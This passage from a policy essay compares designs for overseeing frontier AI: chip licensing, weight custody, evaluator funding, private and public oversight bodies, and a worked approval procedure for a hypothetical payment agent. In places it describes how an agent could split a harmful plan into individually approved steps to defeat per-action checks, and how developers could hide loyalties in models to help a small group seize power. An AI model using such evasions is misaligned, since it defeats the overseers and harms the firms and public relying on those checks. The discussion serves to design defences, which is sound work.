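| ASML | New chipmaking machines | After a year or more |
| TSMC or Nvidia | New chips | After months, because existing chips keep running |
| US Commerce Department | Permission to export chips | At the next shipment |
| Cloud company | Computers already running the model | Within minutes |

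An earthquake or blockade in Taiwan would delay new models much more than it would interrupt existing ones. A cloud company could disrupt a developer sooner than TSMC could, but a developer that rents from two cloud companies can survive losing one, while it has no comparable substitute for TSMC.

Governments can use these suppliers to impose conditions on buyers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of Nvidia chips to G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, with a limit of 35,000 chips for each company. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Because this form of authorisation relies on control of supply, the department could refuse the next order from a company that broke the conditions, but it could not switch off the chips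 already delivered. A chip licence would allow it to do both.

Nvidia has similar leverage. In Southeast Asia, it reportedly made cloud companies join Fleet Intelligence to qualify as official partners, which gives them preferred access to its chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). But Nvidia earns money from the customers it monitors, so it has a reason not to look too hard for diverted chips. Government inspectors can reduce this conflict of interest by counting some of the chips themselves instead of relying only on Nvidia's data.

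Concentration does help oversight in one way, since a new rule needs the cooperation of only a few companies. Ansari warns that this opportunity is shrinking. If other countries learn to make advanced chips, the present suppliers will lose some of their power to cause a stoppage and to enforce an agreement.

### Two people to open the weights

Companies already divide access to model weights among their own staff. OpenAI said in 2024 that more than one person had to approve access to the storage holding its research models' weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, that two people had to authorise access to the weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. If the limit were one megabyte a second, copying out one terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, which would give security staff time to notice.

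A two-person rule protects against one dishonest employee or one stolen password, but not against the company itself, because the chief executive may be able to order both people to approve. Heron's custodian is a stronger check because Alder cannot dismiss it. For sensitive work, the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests another possibility, a data centre that rival parties build and guard together.

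Hardware can also help with custody. Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting weights so that only approved devices can unlock them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that existing chips can protect weights, although most lack full built-in governance features. It also describes TALOS, a system that ties each running program to a single identity so that nobody can secretly run a second copy. TALOS would help the custodian enforce the cap on copies of Heron.

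None of this recovers weights that Alder has published or that a thief has copied in unencrypted form. Chip licences might still limit how many copies anyone could run, since each copy needs computing power. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so controls on large clusters would offer only partial protection.

### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator needs money and usually access to a company's models. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, argue that many evaluators are so small that one company's contract matters a great deal to them. They cite Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

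Under one proposal, frontier developers would pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company that spent 20 billion dollars a year would contribute 10 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Any evaluator that worked with only one company would have to stop working with it after a set period.

| Source of money | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can cut off the money |
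|---|---|---|
| The company under evaluation | The company | The company, by hiring someone else |
| A voluntary common fund | The fund | The contributing companies |
| A compulsory levy | The fund or a regulator | The legislature |
| Public funding | A ministry or public agency | The government or legislature |
| Philanthropy | Usually the evaluator, within the donor's aims | The donor |

The common fund would stop a single company from punishing an evaluator, but its contributors could still leave together after an unwelcome report. A law could make the payments compulsory, as payments to some bank supervisors already are. The fund's administrator would also become a new single point of failure, because one lenient official could pick lenient evaluators for the whole industry. The experiment in Gujarat offers little reassurance because it did not test central payment alone.

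Evaluators funded by government, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, do not depend on companies for money, but they do depend on ministers, who may hope to attract AI investment. Evaluators funded by donations, such as METR, can be free to criticise both companies and governments. However, Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support the work, and a donor may also own shares in an AI company.

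Having several sources of funding protects an evaluator against the loss of any one of them, but they may all shrink at once. In a slump in AI investment, companies would cut their contracts, a levy based on capital spending would raise less, and donors whose wealth is in technology shares would have less to give. The models already in use would still need testing, and a reserve covering two years' costs would help an evaluator continue that work.

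Alder could still withdraw access to Heron, even if the institute's funding is secure. A law or long-term contract could guarantee access for a fixed period. The custodian could also run the institute's tests on its own copy of Heron, so Alder could not end them early. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected way for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

### Objections to locks in hardware

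A chip licensing system could create a worse single point of failure than the ones it removes. Anyone who stole the signing key could license any number of chips, and anyone who destroyed every copy of it could eventually shut them all down. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licence renewal as a "pause button", and such a button would be an obvious target.

Petrie would use different keys for different batches of chips, keep encrypted backups in several places and require several independent parties to sign. Suppose a single key has a 1 in 50 chance of being stolen each year. If five holders each had a share instead, any three could sign, and each share had the same independent risk of theft, the chance of a thief getting enough shares to sign would fall to about 1 in 13,000. The holders could also still sign after losing two shares. But if all five stored their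 shares in the same kind of device, one flaw could expose them all.

The second objection is political, because whoever signs the licences could use them to silence a newspaper, ruin a competitor or threaten another country's hospitals. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disabling because it would concentrate so much leverage in one place. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse" and suggest several protections. The system could require major states to approve every rule jointly, or the hardware could verify what chips did without being able to stop them. General rules would also be harder to turn against one opponent than licences that officials grant case by case.

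They also suggest a "bill of rights" that would always let chips run small jobs and approved programs, even without a licence. A hospital could then keep using an approved diagnostic model during a dispute between governments. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in these permanent permissions, and an approved model might later prove dangerous. Joint approval protects against one abusive government, but not against several that want to suppress the same people. Verification alone avoids most of the coercion but leaves enforcement to courts and diplomacy.

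Better algorithms may weaken control over chips even if the locks work perfectly. Suppose that training a model like Heron takes 10,000 chips today, and that the number halves every year. After five years it would take about 310. A licence rule for clusters of more than 1,000 chips would stop covering such models in the fourth year. Lowering the threshold would cover them again, but it would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

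Petrie and colleagues accept that hardware controls can govern only the models that need the most computing power. Those are also likely to be the models with dangers nobody has seen before. If overseers controlled these models before smaller groups could train equally capable ones, and that lead lasted four years, overseers would have four years to study the risks and prepare defences.

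## Proposed arrangements of separate oversight bodies

A chip licence can enforce a decision about an AI system, and a common fund can pay its testers, but somebody still has to decide what the system may do. Several researchers have proposed arrangements for deciding this, but they disagree about whether the overseers should be public or private and whether any outsider should have the power to stop a company.

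### Private overseers with a public licence

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to oversee frontier developers. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards, audit its member developers once a year and certify those that met the standards. Joining would be voluntary, but certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Victims could still sue if a model run by the developer escaped and caused the harm.

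The commission would include officials such as the director of NIST, along with members appointed by Congress and the president. It could investigate a private body and revoke its licence, but it would have no broad power to write rules, because Ball wants to limit political interference.

Competing overseers might attract clients by being lenient. To prevent this, Ball proposes that if the commission revoked a body's licence, every developer the body had certified would lose its legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax body.

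Whether this works depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose losing its protection would cost Alder 50 million dollars, and a lenient body would save it 5 million a year. Alder would gain by choosing the lenient body unless it thought the yearly chance of revocation was above 10 per cent. If most of the industry had joined the same body, the commission might hesitate to expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, much as the Swiss regulator hesitated to close Credit Suisse. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to keep it for serious misconduct. A milder penalty, such as banning the body from taking new clients, would be easier to use.

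Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a similar scheme. Fathom campaigns for this approach, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper, though the views were his own. The government sets the outcomes, such as an acceptable level of risk, and the licensed bodies work out technical criteria for achieving them. Officials accountable to voters therefore decide how much danger the public should accept. Fathom also wants each state to recognise the others' standards, as they do with driving licences. Developers would avoid having to follow fifty sets of rules, but they could choose the most lenient state as well as the most lenient verifier.

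Under either version, a developer that failed its audit could still release its model and take its chances in court.

### A supervisor inside the laboratory

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an outside supervisor be able to prevent a model's release. The supervisor would work inside the laboratory but draw a salary from a fund supported by all participating laboratories. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could halt only actions on a published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, or letting AI agents work outside a sealed test environment.

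An emergency halt would be short, and only the outside body could extend it. The laboratory could appeal quickly. Supervisors would also have to record decisions not to act, so that others could review them.

The arrangement would begin as a contract. The halts would take effect only when a set number of laboratories had signed, so that the first company to sign would not be at a disadvantage. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company facing an expensive halt might withdraw or move the work abroad, so they think the arrangement will eventually need a law.

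For now they ask laboratories only to publish certain facts, including who holds each power, how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If a model takes four months to build and six to check, and the laboratory starts its successor as soon as the first is built, the successor will be ready two months before the first model's review ends. The published figures would reveal this backlog, although the length of a review is not a reliable measure of its quality.

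The outside body would have five to seven members serving three-year terms, none of them from an organisation it judges. It would need at least five contributors, because none could supply more than 20 per cent of its money. Under its proposed terms, it would only judge companies' published answers, not regulate the companies. Elsewhere in the paper, however, it runs the common fund, defines what counts as a completed review and decides whether to extend a halt. Doing all of these jobs could make it a single point of failure itself. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if the idea spreads.

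### Separate evidence for each act

Overseers can also check what an AI agent does, one act at a time. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, compares this with medicine, where nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a valid licence and other evidence. His system would work in four steps:

1. The agent declares which action it intends to take, and a central hub assigns the request a random number.
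2. The agent collects signed statements from independent sources, each confirming different facts. Before putting new software into service, it might need one source to confirm that the tests passed, another that two people approved the code, and another that a scan found no serious vulnerabilities.
3. The hub checks each statement's signature, request number and expiry time, then applies a fixed rule. It refuses the request if any statement is missing.
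4. If the statements satisfy the rule, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision in a log that shows if anyone later alters it.

Because each statement carries the request number, an agent cannot reuse the evidence for one action to justify another. But a statement with a genuine signature may still be false, and the rule may be bad. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that an agent could divide a harmful plan into steps that are each legitimate. For example, Heron might obtain proper evidence for 100 separate payments of 4,900 dollars to real suppliers and still empty a freight firm's account of 490,000 dollars.

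The hub is another weakness. It cannot forge the other parties' signatures, but it keeps the list of signatures it accepts and can carry out the action itself. Whoever controls the hub could therefore add a false source to the list or skip the check, and so act without the other parties' approval. Outsiders who inspected the log might discover this afterwards, but to prevent it, someone other than the hub would have to check the statements before the action went ahead.

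In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes attaching the evidence to a longer-lasting permission. He argues that audits describe an AI system but don't determine whether it may operate in a particular place for a particular purpose. He proposes a certificate that would determine this and would state its scope, conditions and expiry date. The authority could revoke it after an incident.

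For dangerous uses, the system would have to reach a minimum score on each of five measures: risk, alignment with human goals, effects on outsiders, human control and the quality of its records. A system that scored 95 on four measures and 20 on human control would average 80, but it would fail if the minimum were 70. The rule makes sense only if a high risk score means low risk. Saparning's certificate is also the licence, so nobody makes a separate decision after certification.

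### Certifying countries

A national regulator may be lenient towards a developer that its government regards as a national champion. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would oversee its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that oversight met international standards.

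According to *International Governance of Civilian AI*, other countries could put pressure on an uncertified country by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include its AI. A government that let its developers ignore the certification standards could then lose export markets.

Such bans would be expensive for the importing countries too, and those countries might not enforce them against one that makes many of their phones. Violations would also be hard to detect, because a shirt looks the same whether or not the factory used uncertified AI to plan its shifts.

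| Proposal | Who measures | Who certifies | Who authorises | Who holds the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, and Fathom | Licensed private bodies | The same private bodies | The developer | The developer and its suppliers |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | A supervisor inside the laboratory | Nobody | The developer, unless the supervisor halts it | The developer and its suppliers |
| Salfeld-Nebgen | Independent sources, each for its own facts | The same sources, by signing statements | The hub, under a fixed rule | The hub controls the power to act |
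| Saparning | Standard tests, with evidence that others can verify | A certifying authority | The same authority | Operators, who can check the certificate |
| Trager and colleagues | Each country's own system | The international organisation, for countries | Each country | Importing countries control access to their markets |

### When a few people control the AI

Most of these designs aim mainly to prevent accidents and misuse by customers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group, possibly including the leaders of a company or government, could use AI to seize power. In the past, people attempting this have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and could be defeated if enough of them refused. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, such refusals would matter much less.

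They described several ways this could happen. A head of state might deploy military AI that obeys no one else. A developer might hide a loyalty to its chief executive in systems that the government later buys. Or a few people might keep for themselves a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. They recommended rules against such uses, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the most powerful capabilities. However, each additional user might misuse the model or let someone steal it.

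Nobody has yet used AI to take over a country, so the argument rests on reasoning about what AI could replace. If the argument is right, overseers need independence from the government as well as from the developer. An agency that answers to the president might restrain a developer but approve the president's request for an army of obedient machines. Private overseers who examined only released models could miss one that a chief executive kept for personal use.

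### The case for one agency

The main alternative to separate bodies is a single public agency that tests models, sets the standard and issues licences. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, spoke to the US Senate in favour of licensing. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework under which the regulator could audit applicants.

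*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests the American regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power as models. Under its proposal, a developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that its system is acceptably safe, before starting development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a more gradual route. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs and later submit risk assessments. Eventually, they might need approval for particular runs.

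An agency with its own testers could act quickly. If they found one morning that Heron was paying false invoices, the director could suspend its licence by noon. The people writing next year's standard would work in the same building and could ask what had gone wrong. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that power over development would help a regulator anticipate developments and adapt its rules sooner. It also favours regulating models before release, because thieves could steal a dangerous model even if its developer never meant to sell it.

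The need for expertise may be the best argument for concentrating oversight in one body. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues estimate in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) that public bodies auditing advanced AI might need hundreds of employees in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union. If a country could recruit only 120 good testers, a single agency could have specialists in biology, hacking and deception working together every day. Four bodies of 30 people might each lack an expert in biological weapons.

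Some tests also give testers access to sensitive information. Partly for this reason, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that examine a model's internal workings. Sharing this information with several organisations would create more places from which it could leak.

A single agency would also be easier to blame after a disaster. Four bodies might each document that they had done their own part correctly, but the director of a single agency could not claim that the danger was somebody else's job. With only one agency, developers also could not look for a more lenient one.

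The evidence for this case is limited. Stein and colleagues examined nine auditing systems in industries from aviation to finance. Public bodies generally did more of the auditing where the risks were serious, the checks were difficult and a few firms dominated the market. This finding describes how governments oversee dangerous industries but doesn't show how well that oversight works. Stein and colleagues also thought private auditors, under public supervision, might be more efficient at checking companies' management and security, and at tests that need only a model's answers. Their study therefore supports a strong public tester more than putting every function in one agency.

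### Replies, and where the two sides part

The right kind of separation can avoid some of these problems. Developers can shop for leniency when several overseers offer the same service and the developer picks one, as under Ball's scheme. Alder could not do this if each body had a different job and Alder chose none of them. Separate bodies can also stop a system as fast as one agency can, if any of them may do it alone. They are slower mainly at granting new power.

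Clear responsibility does not guarantee that anyone will catch a mistake in time. The FAA was clearly responsible for approving the Boeing 737 MAX, but it did not understand the software that led to the crashes. A single AI agency would also control most of the evidence about its own mistakes, so outsiders might not know what to ask until after an accident.

Ball objects to a central regulator for different reasons. He expects both developers and people whose work AI threatens, such as teachers, doctors and lawyers, to influence it, because one agency would give them all a single place to press for restrictions. He also doubts that Congress would fund it properly. The American bureau that enforces chip export controls had supporters in both parties but too little money and outdated computer systems. The warning is fair, but splitting an inadequate budget among four public bodies would make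 the shortage worse. Ball would turn to private money, which could make overseers dependent on whoever provides it.

The main disagreement is between people who mainly fear delay, or risks that neither of two bodies handles, and people who mainly fear a wrong decision that nobody can reverse. The first group prefers one agency, while the second accepts slower approvals to get a second opinion from people who report to a different director. They also disagree about whether courts, legislators and journalists could correct a powerful agency before it did lasting harm. A country could reasonably let one agency handle routine licences and require a second body's consent only for a short list of approvals that would be dangerous or hard to undo.

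### A request to let Heron spend more

The following procedure illustrates how these designs could be combined, and nobody has tried it. Twenty freight firms now use Heron, and a clerk must approve any payment above 5,000 dollars. Alder wants Heron to make payments of up to 100,000 dollars without approval. The testing institute, the certification body, the licensing agency and the custodian keep their separate functions, but a second testing institute joins the first.

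1. Alder files a numbered request naming the exact version of Heron, the firms and the new limit. Every later document must carry that number.
2. A common fund chooses and pays the two institutes, which have 30 days. One puts Heron through simulated assignments that include false invoices. The other studies its past payments and internal workings. Neither sees the other's results until both have submitted their reports.
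3. The certification body has 15 days to compare the reports with its published standard. It may not average them, so if either contains a failing result, it must refuse or order another test. A certificate lasts 90 days and covers only what the request describes.
4. The licensing agency has 15 days to consider what the standard leaves out, such as whether a small firm could survive a mistaken payment of 100,000 dollars. It may allow less than the certificate covers but not more, and the licence may not outlast the certificate.
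5. The custodian, which also holds the passwords that Heron uses to pay bills, checks both documents itself. It confirms that every running copy is the certified version, then raises the limit.

This takes up to 60 days, half of them for testing that a single agency would also have to do.

Any of the five organisations can suspend the higher limit for 14 days by giving written reasons. Heron then goes back to asking a clerk about payments above 5,000 dollars, so ships do not wait in port during the dispute. A second organisation must agree to extend the suspension. If none does, the higher limit returns and applies until the licence expires.

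If a body misses its deadline, that counts as a refusal. Alder may then ask a standby body, named in advance, to complete the overdue step within 15 days. If two bodies disagree, they may reconsider once, with the evidence available to both. If they still disagree, the request fails, and Alder may file again after 60 days with new evidence.

In an emergency, the licensing agency can lower the limit, remove firms from the licence or suspend Heron, but it cannot skip a test or grant a new power. That restriction could cause problems if a storm closed a major port and the clerks had hundreds of large payments to approve. Alder could prepare by applying in advance for a limited storm setting, which the five organisations would examine without time pressure.

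### Four ways the procedure could fail

Suppose the licensing agency has come to serve Alder's interests. It cannot issue a certificate or license more than one allows, so Alder gets at most the power that the certification body has already judged acceptable. But the public loses the agency's own judgement about the small firms, and the custodian will not notice because the licence is valid. The agency could also help Alder by using emergency powers against its competitors or by refusing their requests, which is easy because one refusal is enough to block a request. A court that could demand reasons and order a new decision, but could not grant anything itself, would offer some protection.

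A faulty test would be more dangerous if both institutes used it. If each institute misses one dangerous flaw in ten and their misses are independent, both will miss one flaw in a hundred. If a fifth of the misses have a shared cause, the beta-factor model implies that both will miss about 2.6 in a hundred. The figure could approach ten in a hundred if both institutes rented the same test environment or used the same AI model to analyse their results. The other three bodies would probably let through the flaws that both institutes missed.

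Planting flaws in the test material would show how often the two institutes miss the same ones. If each institute missed 20 of 200 planted flaws and their misses were independent, about two would escape both. If ten escaped both, one institute should change its method. The agency could also start with five firms instead of twenty to limit the losses from an undetected flaw.

Suppose a strike stops the certification body from responding. Heron keeps its old limit and the standby body takes over, so the damage is small. But the standby arrangement creates another route to approval. If the licensing agency controlled both the certification body's budget and the choice of standby, it could cut the budget until the certification body stopped working, then send Alder to a more lenient standby. Someone other than the licensing agency must therefore choose the standby, which should apply the same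 published standard.

The custodian failing to respond would be worse, because it carries out the stops. If it ignored a suspension, Heron could keep making large payments until the licence expired, and perhaps afterwards. The freight firms' banks could provide a second barrier by refusing any payment above 5,000 dollars unless a public register showed a current licence. The register would have to be reliable, and a body other than the custodian should run it.

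The procedure has no good defence against a minister who can appoint and dismiss the heads of all five organisations. Such a minister would be a sufficient coalition alone, and could get two favourable reports, a certificate, a licence and the custodian's consent with every document in order.

Long, staggered terms would help if the minister could not dismiss people early. If each head served for ten years and one post became vacant every two years, a government that lasted eight years would fill four of the five posts. The remaining head could still block a grant, because one refusal is enough under this procedure. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes protection from early dismissal doubtful for federal agencies that exercise executive power. At least one of the five bodies would probably have to be outside the president's control, perhaps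 as a state agency or a private institute with its own endowment.
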